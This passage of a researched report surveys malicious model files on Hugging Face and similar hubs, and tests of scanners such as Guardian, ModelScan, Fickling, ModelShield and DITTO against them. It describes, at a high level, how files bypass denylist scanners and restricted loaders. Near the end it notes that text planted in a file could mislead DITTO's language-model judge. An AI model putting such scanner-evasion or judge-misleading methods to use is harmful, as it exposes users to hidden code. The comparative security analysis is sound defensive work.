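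The same dates weaken the case as evidence for the bounty programme. Unless Akçam reported the flaw in the programme's first weeks, the rule was already running when the report arrived. Protect AI may have used the report to refine the rule, but it has not said so. The warning was also vague. It described a custom layer that would run code when someone used the model, but this attack ran when the model was loaded. A user could not have told this warning from one on a harmless model.

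Keras 3.9 introduced the limit on imports, but the official records differ on which earlier versions are vulnerable. The CVE record lists versions below 3.8.0 as affected, while GitHub's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), the advisory from Keras's own repository, lists 3.9 as the first fixed version. Digregorio and colleagues also give 3.9, so it is safer to assume that 3.8.0 is vulnerable. The fix in 3.9 was only partial. GitHub's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) records a later bypass through Keras's internal functions, CVE-2025-8747.

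### What the totals count

By April 1, 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories on the Hub and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, an average of nearly seven per affected model. Protect AI did not specify whether "models" meant repositories or versions. Guardian had flagged about 3.7% of repositories if it meant the former, or about 1.2% of versions if it meant the latter.

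Neither figure is a rate of malware, because Guardian treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". The totals therefore include models whose creators meant no harm. One of Guardian's rules, which Palo Alto Networks lists as PAIT-KERAS-100, covers Keras models that have a Lambda layer but in which the scanner has found no malicious code, and these models still count as suspicious.

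In February 2026, Guardian rated the 9-billion-parameter Keras version of Google's own Gemma 2 language model "Unsafe". The only finding in Palo Alto Networks' *google / gemma-2-9b-keras* is a custom layer. A Keras file doesn't contain the code for its custom layers, so the user has to get that code from somewhere else, and Palo Alto Networks warns that an attacker could supply a malicious version. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to every custom layer and isn't evidence against Google's model.

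An earlier count used stronger language. According to Axios, Protect AI said in a January 2024 blog post that it had found 3,354 models with malicious code on the Hub since August 2023, and that Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Some of that gap may reflect different thresholds rather than missed attacks, and Protect AI had a product to promote, since the post accompanied the launch of Guardian. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring the Hub. That is far fewer than the 51,700 in the later count, though the methods and periods differ too much for a direct comparison.

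Neither Protect AI nor Palo Alto Networks appears to have published newer totals.

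## How much the scanners catch

Most independent tests have used ModelScan, which anyone can download and run on any file. Researchers have tested Guardian by uploading files to the Hub and reading the labels. There is therefore much less evidence about Guardian, even though it is the scanner huntr's reports are meant to improve.

### Malicious models on public sites

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which loads and runs a model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. They applied it to 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. It identified 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

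Ali and Case then ran four free static scanners on the 41. ModelScan detected 12 (29%) and picklescan 23 (56%). Fickling, a pickle scanner from Trail of Bits, detected 33 (80%), and the open-source scanner ModelAudit detected 38 (93%). The comparison did not include Guardian.

ModelScan's 29% comes from a sample of 41 models, 24 of which have "bypass" in their names, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary malware ModelScan catches. Nine of those 24 name ModelScan as the scanner they bypass, and their makers had probably checked that ModelScan missed them before uploading them. One name also contains "mfv", the abbreviation for huntr's programme, so some of the files may have been made for bounty reports. Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real malware. ModelShield's perfect score isn't evidence of its accuracy, because the sample consists of the models it detected.

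One of the two real cases posed as a version of the language model Qwen2, although its weights file was about 10 kilobytes instead of the expected 300 megabytes. When loaded, it opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the Hub's scanners flagged it. The other, which Hugging Face had already flagged, collected information about the victim's machine and sent it to outside servers. In all, Hugging Face had flagged six of the 41 models, and some of the files in a seventh, when ModelShield scanned them. Ali and Case don't break these figures down by scanner, so the figures can't be used to measure Guardian's performance.

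ModelShield kept running on Hugging Face until August 19 and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164. Two of the 105 were real malware.

### Wrong verdicts and missing ones

A scanner can fail by marking a malicious file as clean or by returning no verdict. Published error rates often cover only the first kind of failure.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling, but not Guardian, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless files and passed 8.4% of the malicious ones. Picklescan passed no malicious files but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones, while Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless ones. These rates count only the files that each tool managed to scan, and ModelScan could not scan 218 of the 1,051. The 8.4% of malicious files that it passed amounts to seven files. Judging by the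 figures, it failed to scan nine more, so it caught 76 of the 92.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan et al., 2026) presents a benchmark designed around this distinction. The researchers, who work at eBay, built synthetic pickle and PyTorch files and grouped copies of the same file into families, so that a renamed copy would not count twice. They knew that 70 of the families were malicious and 65 were harmless. ModelScan gave a verdict on 67 of these 135 families, all correct. It did not complete its analysis of the other 68, of which 48 were malicious. ModelAudit gave a verdict on all 135 and caught every malicious family, but it also flagged 60 of the harmless ones.

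The harm a missing verdict causes depends on how a company handles files without one. Blocking every file that lacks a clean result would have stopped all 48 malicious families, along with 20 harmless ones, while blocking only on a warning would have let all 68 through.

If a scanner gives no verdict on a malicious file, the table counts that as a miss. The second row uses 84 malicious and 252 harmless models from the evaluation in *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load pickle files.

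| Test of ModelScan | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, models found on the Hub | 12 of 41 (29%) | not applicable |
| Ali and Case, *PickleBall*'s models | 75 of 84 (89%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
| Qin and colleagues | 76 of 92 (83%) | 4.9% of those scanned |
| Lan and colleagues, by family | 22 of 70 (31%) | 0 of 65, with 20 unfinished |

The two high catch rates are not independent, since most of Qin and colleagues' malicious files also come from *PickleBall*'s collection, which draws on models from Hugging Face and earlier studies. ModelScan therefore seems to do well on attacks that researchers already knew about and badly on files made to get past it. In Lan and colleagues' test, it had trouble finishing the scan.

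### Guardian's results on the Hub

The test files that Digregorio and colleagues uploaded in 2025 included seven malicious ones. They made no attempt to disguise the exploits, and ran the test several weeks after the flaws had become public. Guardian gave these results:

| Test file | Guardian's result |
|---|---|
| First bypass of Keras's safe mode (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe |
| Later bypass using Keras's own functions | Suspicious |
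| Malicious pickle | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, current Keras format | No issue |
| Malicious Lambda layer, older Keras format | No result |
| Two malicious Skops files | No issue |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both Keras formats | Suspicious |
| No Lambda layer, both Keras formats | No issue |

Guardian flagged three of the seven malicious files. The researchers had expected it to catch the first bypass, which Protect AI had publicised, and the pickle, which was a standard one. They were not surprised that it missed the Skops files, since it had no rules for that format. It flagged the later Keras bypass only under a general rule about Lambda layers, which also flags harmless ones. But it passed a file in the format Keras now recommends, although one of the file's layers opened a command shell.

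Eleven files are too few to give a catch rate. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider test of Guardian and picklescan as run on the Hub, a downloaded copy of picklescan, and ModelScan 0.8.5. The researchers identified 22 routes by which common machine-learning libraries end up loading a pickle, and every scanner missed 19 of them. Guardian did best, but it only partly covered the other three. Of 133 functions that an attacker could misuse from inside a pickle, Guardian missed 89% and the other scanners missed nearly all.

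Both studies used attacks that their own researchers had found, so they show how Guardian performs against unusually capable attackers. Neither tested most of what Guardian does, including scanning GGUF, safetensors and TensorRT files, for which huntr pays the most, and detecting architectural backdoors.

### What the bounties changed

huntr's programme had a part in Liu and colleagues' study from the start. They used its list of formats, which they describe as one of the most extensive available, to decide which libraries to examine. They then reported their findings to huntr. By the time of the August 2025 preprint, they had received $6,000, Protect AI had acknowledged some of the reports and upgraded its online scanner, and more than 40 reports were awaiting review. The version that Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) published at the USENIX Security conference a year later puts the bounty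 at $12,000.

This is better evidence for the programme than Protect AI's own example, CVE-2025-1550, where the detection rule may have been older than the report. Here researchers found gaps in Guardian, and Protect AI paid them and changed the scanner. The price was also low for a search of five major libraries. But the study shows how much Guardian was still missing at some point in the programme's first ten months.

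The scanner mattered because the libraries' maintainers would not or could not close every route. The Keras team fixed one. NVIDIA fixed one in NeMo but put off fixing another for a year because it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable". The developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, considered the route in their software an intended feature.

Later releases have closed some of the gaps in Guardian. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reports that Guardian now flags a sample based on Liu and colleagues' work, but that the paper's own newer test files got past both Guardian and PyTorch's restricted loader. At least one of the old routes was still open on the Hub in March 2026. The fake Qwen2 model used a loading route that Liu and colleagues had published seven months earlier, and Ali and Case know of no earlier real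 attack that did so.

The free scanners have improved less. Qin and colleagues rebuilt seven of the published loading cases and ran the latest releases of ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling on them, but none of the scanners could scan any of the cases. Ali and Case tested ten loading cases and 15 functions from the same study, including some functions that scanners had long recognised. ModelScan 0.8.8 caught two of the ten cases and seven of the 15 functions. On this evidence, users of ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, have gained little from huntr's reports.

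### Why denylists fall behind

ModelScan's denylist can catch a function only if someone has already recognised it as dangerous. The obvious ones, which run a command or execute text as code, are few and well known. But other functions often call them, for purposes such as testing or displaying documentation, and a pickle can call one of these instead, even though its name may not suggest any danger. Liu and colleagues found their 133 functions in Python's standard library and only three add-on packages. Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that a complete denylist would have to cover virtually every Python library.

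Adding more functions to the list also causes false alarms, because legitimate models use some of the same functions as attackers. All 16 of ModelScan's false alarms on *PickleBall*'s models came from one Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can misuse this function, but ordinary models often need it to load, so a scanner can't distinguish the two uses by the function's name alone.

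The number of formats creates a separate problem. A scanner has to find the pickle inside a file before it can check any names, and it does this with its own code instead of the library's. If the library can open a kind of packaging that the scanner can't, the scanner may find nothing to check. Libraries still support old packaging so that old models load. Scanner makers must therefore keep up with every version of every library, including features that the library's developers no longer recommend.

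### What the alternatives cost

An allowlist avoids the search for dangerous functions, but it also blocks harmless models whose functions are missing from the list. *PickleBall* tries to block fewer harmless models by analysing the source code of each machine-learning library and building a separate list for it. In its evaluation, it blocked all the malicious models but failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones (20%). According to Qin and colleagues, 36 of those 51 belonged to YOLO, a popular family of models for detecting objects in images. A user who can't load a model may switch the protection off. When PyTorch made its restricted loader the default, NeMo's developers turned the restriction off in their own software to keep it working.

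*SafePickle* (2026) also objects that restricted loaders, unlike static scanners, open the file and rely on their restrictions to block an attack. If the restrictions fail, the attack has already run.

The Fickling scanner uses an allowlist, and its results vary widely between tests. Trail of Bits built a list from 3,000 files in popular Hugging Face repositories and reported that Fickling caught every malicious file in its own test and cleared 99% of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues found that it flagged nearly all the safe files in their test. They blame its default list, which allows only a few built-in types, so they probably did not test the longer list that Trail of Bits had made for machine learning. When Ali and Case ran Fickling on *PickleBall*'s models, it flagged every harmless file but detected only two of the 84 malicious ones, because it could not read PyTorch's archives. Yet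 Qin and colleagues, using many of the same files, found that it missed about 1% of malicious files. Because the results differ so much, a buyer should test the exact version and settings they plan to use.

A scanner that runs a model and observes its behaviour doesn't need a list of functions. ModelShield records a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection, and identifies which ones the model caused. It then compares their sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Changing the function or the packaging doesn't change what the attack finally does, so ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion cases that Ali and Case tried. It also raised no false alarms on *PickleBall*'s 252 harmless models.

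ModelShield caught only 47 of the 84 malicious models. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything it counts as harmful. Most of those only printed text, and ModelShield was arguably right not to flag such harmless demonstrations. Other missed models needed software that was not installed, or Windows, which ModelShield doesn't support. The more serious weakness is code that waits for a certain date, input or type of machine, since it does nothing while ModelShield is monitoring it.

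Observation is also slow. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, against 2.3 for ModelScan, and one in ten models took longer than 35.5 seconds. A single copy could check about 4,900 models a day. That is practical for new uploads, but checking the more than two million models already on the Hub would take one copy more than a year.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, tries to judge how a model uses a function without running it. It uses the library's own loader to find the pickle, simulates the pickle's instructions, and gives the relevant steps to a language model, which decides whether they look like normal loading. On the researchers' own benchmark, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, taking about 4.2 seconds per file. These results depend heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, DITTO missed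 24 of the 92. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. One such attempt by the researchers failed, but they don't rule out that a better one could work.

Formats that store no code, such as safetensors, remove most of this work, but many people haven't switched. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) still contained pickle-based models, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Restricted formats also limit what people can share. ONNX allows only a fixed set of operations by default, which suits running a finished model better than training it further, and many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it.

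### Protect AI's case for flagging all executable content

Protect AI would not count all the false alarms in these tests as errors, since its policy is to flag anything that can run code, whatever the intent. Lan and colleagues counted warnings on harmless files as false positives in their own benchmark, but say that such a warning can still be useful if the file contains something that could run code. A false alarm also does less harm than a missed attack, since it may waste an hour, while a missed attack can give a stranger control of the machine.

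By that standard, Guardian was right to flag the Lambda layer that did nothing, but it should also have flagged the one that opened a command shell. Missing it was a failure under Protect AI's own policy, regardless of intent.

The policy also produces many warnings. Ali and Case ran the four free scanners on 10,000 of their models, and at least one scanner flagged 565. Manual checks found that only eight of these were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for each real detection. Guardian was not part of that test, but the 1.2% to 3.7% it had flagged on the Hub by April 2025 suggests a similar imbalance. A year later, ModelShield found malicious behaviour in about 0.04% of the models it scanned there. The periods and methods differ, and ModelShield misses dormant code, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 to 90 times.

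Digregorio and colleagues warn that users who see too many such warnings will stop taking them seriously. Qin and colleagues examined all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face's pickle scan had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of the popular YOLO model that used the same lookup function that had set off ModelScan.

Protect AI's policy makes the most sense for a company that can block every flagged file and ask the supplier for a safetensors version. Someone browsing the Hub gets only a warning, and usually can't tell whether it is one of the few that matter.
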